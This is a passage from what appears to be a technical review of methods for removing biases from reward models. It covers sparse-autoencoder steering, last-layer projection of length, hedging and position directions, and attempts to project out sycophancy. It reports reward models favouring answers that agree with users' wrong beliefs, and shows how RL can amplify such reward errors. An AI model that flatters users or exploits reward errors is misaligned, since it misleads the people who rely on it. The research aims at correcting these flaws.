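They also selected features from 500 Markdown and plain answers in RM-Bench, the test benchmark itself, and Hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points. The Markdown and plain answers aren't closely matched. By Liu and colleagues' token counts, right answers in RM-Bench's safety section average 172 tokens in detailed plain text and 385 with Markdown, too large a difference for markup alone to explain. Features selected from these answers may encode length as well as formatting, which would help on two of the three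 Hard comparisons.

Reconstruction appears to reduce accuracy more in a second method. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries to stop reward models from changing their preference when someone paraphrases the answers or appends a line such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users." It trains autoencoders on the reward models themselves, selects 200 of 16,384 features that became more active on the altered answers, and suppresses them almost completely in layer 12. On two recent Skywork models, this restored between 18% and 65% of the reversed preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 87.0% to about 81% in the Llama-based model, and from 83.0% to between 58% and 60% in the Qwen-based one.

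The loss on RewardBench 2 was almost the same for all four lists of zeroed features, which were selected using two datasets and two kinds of alteration. This suggests that the loss came from reconstructing the hidden state, which all four runs did, rather than from zeroing particular features, unless the lists overlapped heavily. The paper's other method supports this explanation. It leaves the hidden state unchanged and uses the autoencoder's features only to compute a learned correction to the final score, and RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the original in both models. These autoencoders were trained on only about 16 million tokens from one set of dialogues, so they may reconstruct mathematics or factual answers worse than Llama Scope would.

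There is a simple way to avoid the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts autoencoders into a language model but keeps the error term e = h − ĥ and adds it back after decoding. Applied to SteerRM, the edited hidden state would be

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where the sum covers the ten selected features, fᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. With nothing zeroed, h′ equals h and the reward doesn't change at all. Any formatting signal that the dictionary missed would remain in the error term, so this version might remove less of the bias. It would at least make clear that the selected features caused whatever changed.

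### What the method needs

SteerRM needs an autoencoder for the reward model's base model. Sun and colleagues used public ones for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and found that the Llama autoencoder reconstructed Skywork's hidden states about as well as those of its base model. The owner of a reward model built on a newer family has to wait for a public autoencoder or train one. Training may not take long if the goal is only to remove a signal. In the classifier experiments, autoencoders reached 85% of their final score after 20 million tokens, a tenth of their training. The losses on RewardBench 2 suggest that preserving everything else is harder.

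Once the dictionary exists, selecting features takes a few minutes on four GPUs, and the edit adds 10% to 15% to the compute needed to score an answer. Someone still has to name the bias and produce pairs of answers that differ only in that respect. Producing these pairs is easy for Markdown, which a program can strip, and harder for length, because a longer version needs extra content. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model before training it on preferences, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. This loses the advantage of leaving an existing model unchanged.

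Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM only by scoring fixed pairs of answers. Neither the paper nor its appendices report training a language model on the edited rewards.

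## Which biases disappear when one direction is projected out?

SteerRM's edits pass through more than twenty later layers before they reach the score. Fein and colleagues use a simpler method, null-space projection, which needs no autoencoder. It edits only the final hidden state, removing one direction just before the scalar head computes the reward. In tests on five reward models, it removed nearly all of the average penalty for hedging and, in four of the five, most of the effect of verbosity. It worked less reliably on preferences for answers in particular positions.

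### An edit to the last layer

To find the direction for verbosity, Fein and colleagues collect the final hidden states of verbose and concise answers to the same questions. They subtract the average concise state from the average verbose one and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction p. The edited hidden state is

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where p·h measures how far the hidden state extends along p, and α is the strength of the edit. An α of 1 removes that component completely. Some biases need several directions, which the researchers first make perpendicular to each other.

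If the scalar head has weights w, the edited state's score (leaving out any constant) is

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The last expression contains the original hidden state, so editing every hidden state has the same effect as replacing the head's weights once, with w′ = w − α(w·p)p. The owner of a reward model can save the new weights and run the model as before, with no extra computation per answer. In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues define their edit directly as this change to the weights.

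Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for content quality and the second for verbosity, and the head's weights are w = (2, 1). Answer A, with hidden state (1, 3), scores 5, and answer B, with (2, 0.5), scores 4.5. Removing the direction p = (0, 1) changes the weights to (2, 0), so A scores 2 and B scores 4. With α at 0.5, the weights would be (2, 0.5), and A would score 3.5 and B 4.25. With α at 1.5, they would be (2, −0.5), which penalises verbosity.

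For the pairs used to compute the direction, the average difference in reward between the verbose and concise versions is proportional to w·p. The edit multiplies w·p by 1 − α, so at full strength (α = 1) the average difference is exactly zero, whether the model originally rewarded or penalised verbosity. If w·p was already zero, the edit changes nothing, even if the hidden states clearly encode verbosity.

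A zero average difference is the right target only if the verbose versions are no better than the concise ones. Suppose their content is also better, and the direction is p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p is 2, and the new weights are (0.8, −0.6). The weight on content has fallen by more than half, and verbosity now lowers the score. The two versions earn the same average reward only because the penalty for verbosity cancels the reward for better content. Score calibration has the same problem when quality varies with length.

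Fein and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing two correct versions of the same solution. Liu and colleagues use the covariance between hidden states and an attribute across ordinary answers. If the attribute is either present or absent, this covariance points in the same direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of answers with and without it. However, those two groups of answers may also differ in quality.

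### Length

Three of the five reward models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training pipeline but have different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is the Allen Institute for AI's 8B model, also built on Llama 3.1, and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model.

For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been expanded. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the reward model is edited.

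| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

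The same formula removed a bonus for verbosity from DeBERTa and reduced a penalty for it in the four recent models. AllenAI-Llama-8B gained 19.3 points on verbose answers without losing accuracy on concise ones, and the two Qwen models also improved clearly. The small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

DeBERTa was 83.7% accurate on verbose answers, but the correct answers in that test were more than twice as long as the incorrect ones. When the lengths were similar, it did no better than guessing. Removing the verbosity direction lowered its accuracy on verbose answers to 46.6%, so it had been relying on length. The edit worked as intended, but the edited reward model showed no ability to recognise a correct solution.

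The gaps of 3 to 6 points that remain in the other models may not be entirely due to bias. Expanding solutions can raise some rewards and lower others. Even if these changes average zero, the extra scatter pulls a usually correct model's accuracy towards 50%.

The penalty on verbose answers may also be specific to this kind of text. Sun and colleagues tested the same AllenAI model, which they call Ins-RM, on RM-Bench and found that it strongly favoured the richer style. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the expanded mathematics solutions, and it may have added mistakes or repetition that deserved a lower score.

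Fein and colleagues also applied the edit to RewardBench 2, using the direction from the mathematics problems. In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the direction works beyond mathematics. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which the researchers interpret as a partial reversal of the model's over-correction. But the model's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, and one would not expect removing an unjustified penalty to lower accuracy.

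The best-of-N tests on chat prompts used a new direction instead of the mathematical one. It was found by sampling 64 answers per prompt and comparing the two longest with the two shortest. This direction suits the chat prompts better, but it may include differences in quality, because the long and short answers could also differ in content.

### Hedging

To test for hedging bias, the researchers compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used multiple-choice questions from GSM8K, MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

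Before the edit, the reward models often scored direct wrong answers above hedged right ones. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer higher only 26.5% of the time. The edit raised this to 68.1%. Across the five models, hedging the right answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the edit, no model's average loss exceeded 1.8 points, and hedging slightly raised accuracy in two models.

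The edit also removed some justified preference for direct answers. Before the edit, on mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got right when neither answer was hedged, it almost always preferred the direct right answer to the hedged version. After the edit, it did so 59.9% of the time. Across all models and datasets, the edited models preferred the hedged version in 23.5% to 44.5% of the cases where they had picked the right answer.

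Fein and colleagues emphasise that the edited models still usually prefer direct answers when they can identify the right one, and hedged answers when they can't. The preference for hedged answers in the second case holds in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, with exceptions for Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B on mathematics. The remaining preference therefore depends on whether the model can identify the right answer, which is an improvement over penalising hedging almost everywhere.

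The edit can overshoot for known answers. Suppose hedging deserves a penalty of 1 point when the model knows the answer and a bonus of 1 point when it doesn't, but the model deducts another 3 points in both cases. Its total adjustments are then −4 and −2. If it knows 80% of the answers, the average adjustment is −3.6. Adding 3.6 points to every hedged answer leaves −0.4 and +1.6, so the justified penalty shrinks from 1 point to 0.4. With equal numbers of known and unknown answers, the same procedure would leave the correct −1 and +1. The edit's effect therefore depends on the mixture of questions used to find the direction.

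The hedging edit transfers to other prompts, though weakly. On RewardBench 2, it changed a reward model's preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty in each answer from 1 to 10 without being shown which version of the reward model had preferred it. The average was 2.40 for the answers preferred before the edit and 3.29 for those preferred after it.

### Answer position

A reward model may also score a right answer differently depending on where it appears among the options in the prompt. Fein and colleagues tested this by moving the right answer through positions A to D and, in a second format, by placing it first or last in a sentence that listed four answers. DeBERTa was more accurate when the right answer came last, while the recent models were more accurate when it came first.

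The edit worked well on DeBERTa. In the multiple-choice format, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on mathematics and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA. AllenAI-Llama-8B improved much less, from 10.8 to 7.9 on mathematics and from 10.8 to 8.0 on PlausibleQA. Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve on any of the four datasets. When the options were listed in a sentence, its gap between the first and last positions on mathematics was 24.3 points, and the edit reduced this only to 19.1.

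One plausible reason is that position affects how well a model identifies the right answer. If the model processes the first option more thoroughly, the resulting error is already part of its estimate of correctness by the final hidden state, and removing a record of the answer's position would not correct it.

Fein and colleagues nevertheless group position with length and hedging as low-complexity biases, which a simple linear edit can reduce, unlike agreement with the user or a preference for particular models' writing styles. Since this definition depends on whether the edit works, they looked for separate evidence in the hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to detect each bias, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

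For verbosity, this probability fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B must therefore encode verbosity in more than one direction. The size of the drop doesn't predict how well the edit works. In Skywork-Llama-8B the probability fell from 0.999 to 0.587, yet the length edit closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap, compared with three quarters in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. This mismatch can occur because a classifier can use any information in the hidden state, while the reward depends only on what the scalar head gives weight to.

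### What the edits cost

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, and was also 69.3% when the researchers combined several edits. Every edit passed their test for whether the loss was smaller than 5 percentage points.

The five-point margin is wide. Fein and colleagues chose it because it was roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the best reward model could drop several places and still pass. The test rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. Including DeBERTa in the average also makes the loss look smaller, because its original accuracy of 26.4% was close to the 25% expected from guessing and had little room to fall. The length edit lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 1.9 points but didn't lower the accuracy of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models.

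The edits can also greatly change the size of the rewards without changing accuracy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, combining the edits roughly halved the average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers, to 5.5 points, while accuracy stayed at 85.4%. In another Skywork model, the hedging edit alone cut the difference from 20.2 to 5.2. This suggests that the removed component encoded much more than hedging, and that the rest of the hidden state contained enough of the same information to preserve the rankings.

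Best-of-N selection depends only on rankings, but reinforcement learning balances the reward against the KL penalty. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying all rewards by a constant changes that balance. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a policy trained on edited rewards might stay closer to its starting point only because the rewards are smaller. A fair comparison would rescale the rewards first.

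### How strong should the edit be?

Fein and colleagues varied α in a related test of confidence. They added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They measured how strongly that label correlated with whether the reward model had chosen the correct answer when the answers had no labels. A higher correlation means the model favours confident labels more often on questions it gets right.

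| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The two Qwen models did best at full strength and the two Llama models at half strength. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain at half strength is smaller than the measurement uncertainty of 0.009, and full strength removed most of its original correlation. The confidence directions probably contain both a general preference for confident labels and useful information about whether the answer is right. Removing them completely does more harm than good in a model that was already fairly well calibrated. At a strength of 1.5, the weight on each direction changes sign and keeps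 half its original size, which explains why the correlation nearly disappears in every model except DeBERTa, which had little correlation to begin with.

Someone applying the edit therefore needs labelled examples to choose its strength as well as pairs to find its direction. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, automates the choice of strength. For each attribute, it selects the strength that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed limit. Using a separate strength for each attribute, rather than one shared strength, increased the average gain by 1.2 points on RM-Bench Hard and by 6.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

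Neither test can detect over-correction, because the right answer in both is always the plainer or shorter one. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but results on Easy and Normal would show whether the chosen strengths were too high.

### Subtraction and projection

Sun and colleagues seem to have found that this kind of edit fails. As a comparison for SteerRM, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers at each layer they targeted, and subtracted it from the hidden states there. The six reward models' average accuracies on RM-Bench fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and guessing would score 50%. They concluded that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

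But subtracting a difference is not the same as projecting it out. Subtraction removes the same vector d from every answer, so the difference between a Markdown answer and its plain version is unchanged:

(h_markdown − d) − (h_plain − d) = h_markdown − h_plain

Subtracting d in the last layer would lower every score by the same amount, w·d, so the ranking would not change. In the earlier example, subtracting (0, 1) from both answers lowers their scores from 5 and 4.5 to 4 and 3.5, and A still wins. Projection removes 3 units of verbosity from A and 0.5 from B, so the two answers no longer differ in verbosity and B wins.

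Subtracting a constant in an early layer moves every answer's hidden state to an unusual position, even if the answer had no Markdown to remove. This can change the ranking because the later layers are not linear. Repeating the subtraction across layers can make the problem worse, because each layer passes most of its hidden state on to the next. Suppose Markdown answers normally have a formatting signal of 1 at every layer, plain answers have 0, and the signal carries over unchanged. Subtracting 1 at each of ten layers leaves them at −9 and −10. They are still 1 apart, but both are far outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

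Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with such an overshoot. Skywork's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard, so a bonus for rich style became a larger penalty. Its accuracy on Normal fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, so the model also lost most of its ability to judge content. URM showed almost the same pattern, while QRM ended near 50% on all three splits.

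The layer where the edit is made also matters. After a projection in the last layer, only the scalar head remains, so each score changes by exactly α(p·h)(w·p). An early edit alters the input to every later layer, and small errors can grow. The AllenAI model appears in both papers. Its average on RM-Bench fell from 70.1% to 59.5% after the early subtractions, while its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.9 points after the length projection. The biases and benchmarks differ, but the larger drop after the early edits is consistent with this explanation.

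So the failed subtraction doesn't show that debiasing requires sparse features. In BiasReducer's tests on the last layer, the covariance directions worked much better than the sparse autoencoder's decoder directions, although Liu and colleagues used the autoencoder to identify the attributes. Projection may still be a poor way to remove a preference for Markdown. Sun and colleagues argue that formatting and content become increasingly mixed in later layers, and Fein and colleagues did not test formatting. One could test whether the sparse features are worth the extra effort by projecting the average Markdown direction out of the early layers in one run and out of the last layer in another, then comparing both runs with SteerRM on all three RM-Bench splits.

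## Can sycophancy be removed in the same way?

Fein and colleagues also tried to project sycophancy out of their five reward models. On average, the edited models switched to users' wrong suggestions slightly less often, but they also used correct suggestions far less. This can happen when an edit lowers the reward for all agreement, including agreement with users who are right.

### Right and wrong suggestions

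To test a reward model for sycophancy, researchers add a suggestion to a question and see whether the scores change. Suppose a user asks for the largest planet and adds, "I think the answer is Saturn." If the reward model scores "Jupiter" higher without the remark but "Saturn" higher with it, the suggestion has turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Fein and colleagues call agreement with a wrong suggestion regressive sycophancy and agreement with a right one, such as Jupiter, progressive sycophancy, which a good reward model should show.

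A suggestion can also be evidence. If a question has four options, and users suggest the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one equally often, a user is 4.5 times as likely to suggest option B when B is right as when A is right. On one such question, a reward model's own estimate might be 40% for A and 30% for B, and a suggestion of B should then make B about 3.4 times as probable as A. On another, its own estimate might be 97% for A and 1% for B, and A should remain about 22 times as probable as B after the same suggestion. If differences in reward represented the logarithms of these odds, the correct bonus for agreement would be log(4.5), or about 1.5 points, on both questions, and only a bonus above that would be sycophancy.

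*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models, requiring that their answers stay the same when a user merely asserts authority and change when the context supports a different answer. By that standard, a bare "I think" presumably deserves no bonus, and losing progressive agreement isn't a drawback. Fein and colleagues do count it as one, which seems right if users often know something that the reward model doesn't.

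### From human preferences to reward models

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that reward models learn sycophancy from people. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred, with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

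"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Some of this may reflect a preference for polished, detailed answers, because people wrote these corrections, while the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 samples. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

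Recent work has narrowed this account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy in language models arises mainly before preference training, which contributes less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers in three preference datasets are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. If so, a reward model learns justified and unjustified agreement from the same data, which makes it harder to remove only the unjustified kind.

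### How often reward models agree

Fein and colleagues calculated the rates below using only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
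| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always agreed with right suggestions, but it also agreed with more than half of the wrong ones, so it seems to give a large bonus for agreement. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. That doesn't necessarily mean the wrong suggestions overrode answers it could reliably get right, because a weak model gets some questions right by luck and the filter keeps those too. Even for the stronger models, the filter keeps questions they got right by a narrow margin, where any change to the prompt might reverse the result.

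In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) also found sycophancy in a test with longer answers. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing a user's false belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

### What the projection removed

Fein and colleagues found a direction for agreement by adding a suggestion to each question and comparing the final hidden states of answers that repeated it with those of answers that gave another option. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the suggested answer before and after this direction was removed, on two of the four datasets. The columns for wrong suggestions cover questions the model had originally answered correctly. Unlike in the previous table, the columns for right suggestions cover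 questions it had originally answered incorrectly, so agreeing with the suggestion corrects a mistake.

| Reward model | GSM8K, wrong suggestion (%) | GSM8K, right suggestion (%) | BigBench, wrong suggestion (%) | BigBench, right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 → 78.5 | 61.1 → 24.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 → 42.2 | 69.1 → 24.7 | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |
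| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 → 22.3 | 35.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 → 46.9 | 50.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |

Across all five models and four datasets, agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 5 to 6 points on average, and agreement with correct ones fell by 24. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals in the hidden state.

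Some of the loss would occur even without such overlap. Let b be the bonus for agreement and m the margin by which a reward model prefers its own answer based on content alone. The model switches to the user's answer whenever b is greater than m, whoever is right, so reducing b lowers both rates, and removing it would bring both to zero. Both rates fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and rose slightly in two. We would expect this if the edit mainly changed b, because changing b moves both rates in the same direction.

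Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users' suggestions are wrong. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 20.5 points and its agreement with right ones fell by 40.2. This improves its accuracy only if wrong suggestions on questions it can answer are at least about twice as common as right suggestions on questions it can't.

AllenAI-Llama-8B's result on GSM8K is the exception, and a change in b can't explain it. The edited model agreed with wrong suggestions more often and with right suggestions much less often, so the edit must also have changed how the model judged the content of the answers.

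An edit can also affect content. In the earlier example, projecting out (0.6, 0.8) changed the head's weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the second number in the hidden state records agreement instead of verbosity, and the answers that repeated the suggestion were also better on average. The same edit then changes the weight on agreement from 1 to −0.6, which turns a bonus into a penalty.

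Now suppose the right answer has a quality of 0.4 and the wrong one 0. If the user suggests the wrong answer, the original model prefers it, 1.0 to 0.8, while the edited model prefers the right answer, 0.32 to −0.6. If the user suggests the right answer, the original model prefers it, 1.8 to 0. The edited model gives it 0.32 − 0.6 = −0.28 and prefers the wrong answer, which scores 0. It therefore rejects an answer it would have chosen if the user had said nothing. The before-and-after results can't show this damage, because they include right suggestions only for questions the model originally got wrong.

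Even this example doesn't reproduce the AllenAI result. A smaller positive weight on quality leaves the ranking of answers by quality unchanged, so both rates would still move in the same direction. In the real model, the removed direction probably contained part of what the model used to distinguish correct from incorrect mathematical answers.

### Can a classifier tell the two kinds of agreement apart?

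Fein and colleagues offer separate evidence from the repeated-projection test they also used for length. The linear classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. Before any projection, it scored between 0.491 and 0.771 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance. The corresponding scores for length were 0.837 for one model and above 0.99 for the other four. The researchers interpret the low sycophancy scores as a sign that both kinds of agreement share a direction.

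The length and sycophancy results are not quite comparable, because the length classifier had to detect verbosity, whereas the sycophancy classifier had to detect whether the user was right, which requires information about the correct answer. The five reward models also rank in the same order by sycophancy classifier score as by the earlier gap between their rates of agreement with right and wrong suggestions, with Skywork-Qwen-8B highest and DeBERTa lowest. With only five models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the test measures how well a reward model recognises correct answers. The test doesn't show whether agreement itself has a single direction.

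### A preference for particular models' writing

Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to linear edits. To measure this preference, they calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model, adjusting for length, and subtracted the median for nine other models. A high value means the answer resembles that model's writing more than the others'. They then correlated these values with the rewards.

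The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher rewards to answers resembling the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A preference for a reward model's own family doesn't fully explain this, because AllenAI-Llama-8B is built on Llama 3.1 but had a correlation of 0.27 with the Qwen model's style and only 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's.

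These correlations don't control for answer quality, so an unbiased reward model could produce them if answers in the Qwen model's style were better on average. The evidence that a linear edit can't remove the preference for that style is also weaker than for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues argue that style is mixed with content and varies between prompts. But in their repeated-projection test, the classifier's scores for style fell from 0.659–0.850 to 0.534–0.621 after one removal. The scores for answer position, which they classify as correctable, fell similarly.

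### Would a different edit work?

The choice of examples may have caused some of the damage. Fein and colleagues kept the user's suggestion fixed and changed the answer, so any average difference in correctness between the answers became part of the direction. Keeping the answer fixed and changing the suggestion would cancel out correctness. For example, one could compare the hidden states for "The answer is Jupiter" when the user has suggested Jupiter and when the user has suggested Saturn. Removing the resulting direction might do less harm to the model's judgement of content, but it would still reduce agreement with users who are right.

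Avoiding that loss requires a signal that distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports such a signal in language models, where sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise have distinct linear directions, and each behaviour can be changed without affecting the others. However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that sycophancy depends on some of the same weights that a language model uses more generally to revise its answers in response to information in the prompt. Both could be true, since a network may represent whether a claim is correct but use the same mechanism to act on true and false claims. Neither result shows what the final hidden state of a reward model contains.

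Using several directions may remove more sycophancy than using one. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) edited a language model's activations at layer 15 while it read the prompt and at layer 20 while it wrote the answer. On 300 test questions, the layer 15 edit alone closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, the layer 20 edit alone closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%. The combined effect is almost the sum of the separate ones, so the two edits seem to affect largely different parts of the behaviour. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) instead switches off a single sparse feature at the layer where this most reduces sycophantic answers. These measurements of sycophancy don't show whether the models still accepted correct suggestions.

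Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did edit the scores of reward models. They trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to produce a sycophancy score S, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward:

corrected reward = R − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt. In one experiment, the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM chose among up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems. With the original reward, choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, but with the corrected reward the dependence decreased. This is an easier case for a penalty than factual suggestions, because a user's liking for a poem is weak evidence of its quality and the reward model loses little by ignoring it.

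Changing the prompt can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues started the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, but the improvement was limited. For the hardest misconceptions, the unprompted reward model chose a sycophantic answer from 4,096 options about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The prompted model's rate was much closer to the unprompted model's than to the ideal judge's.

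Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that applies only when the user is wrong:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y) · F(x)

A is 1 if answer y agrees with the user, and F is 1 if the user's belief is false; both are otherwise 0. When optimisation is weak, λ(x) is approximately the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones, or zero if the correcting answers already score higher. The penalty stops training from making the language model more sycophantic on these prompts, but doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. Shapira and colleagues propose using the penalty during the language model's training. It changes only the score, so the reward model doesn't need retraining.

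The penalty rightly leaves agreement with correct users alone, but applying it requires values for A and F. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is difficult to detect when a user's opinion is implicit. F is even harder to determine, since a reward model that could reliably detect when the user was wrong would hardly need the penalty. They also haven't tested the penalty in training.

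The reward model's own scores could provide a rough substitute for F. One could score the answers with the user's suggestion deleted, keep that ranking if one answer leads by a wide margin, and otherwise use the scores with the suggestion included. This follows the reasoning in the four-option example, where the suggestion matters only if the model is unsure. It would double the computation needed for scoring, and it would fail whenever the reward model was confidently wrong. Deleting "I think the answer is Saturn" is easy, but in one of Shapira and colleagues' examples the user asks why "so-called experts lie about climate change", and deleting that opinion would change the question.

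## What happens to a language model trained on the corrected rewards?

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers collected in advance. Training moves a language model towards whichever answers earn the most reward, including kinds that rarely appear in the benchmark. If a correction leaves some feature overvalued, training can make that feature common in the language model's answers, even when the reward model's benchmark accuracy is high.

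### Why accuracy on fixed pairs isn't enough

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best solution, which shows how strongly training can amplify an error. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers contains a flourish that earns an undeserved 3 points, all other answers score the same, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the flourish by e⁶, or about 403, so it would appear in about 29% of the trained model's answers. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs of the starting model's answers would contain about two flourishes, and misjudging both pairs would cost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

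A reward model's accuracy does partly predict the performance of a policy optimised against it. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

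### Training on relabelled pairs

Huang et al. and Shinoda et al. tested their corrections with DPO on about 60,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest out of five answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and other researchers had already sampled the answers from the language model to be trained. A correction affects training only by changing which answers make up the pairs. The language model doesn't write new answers for the reward model to score during training, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than it would in reinforcement learning.

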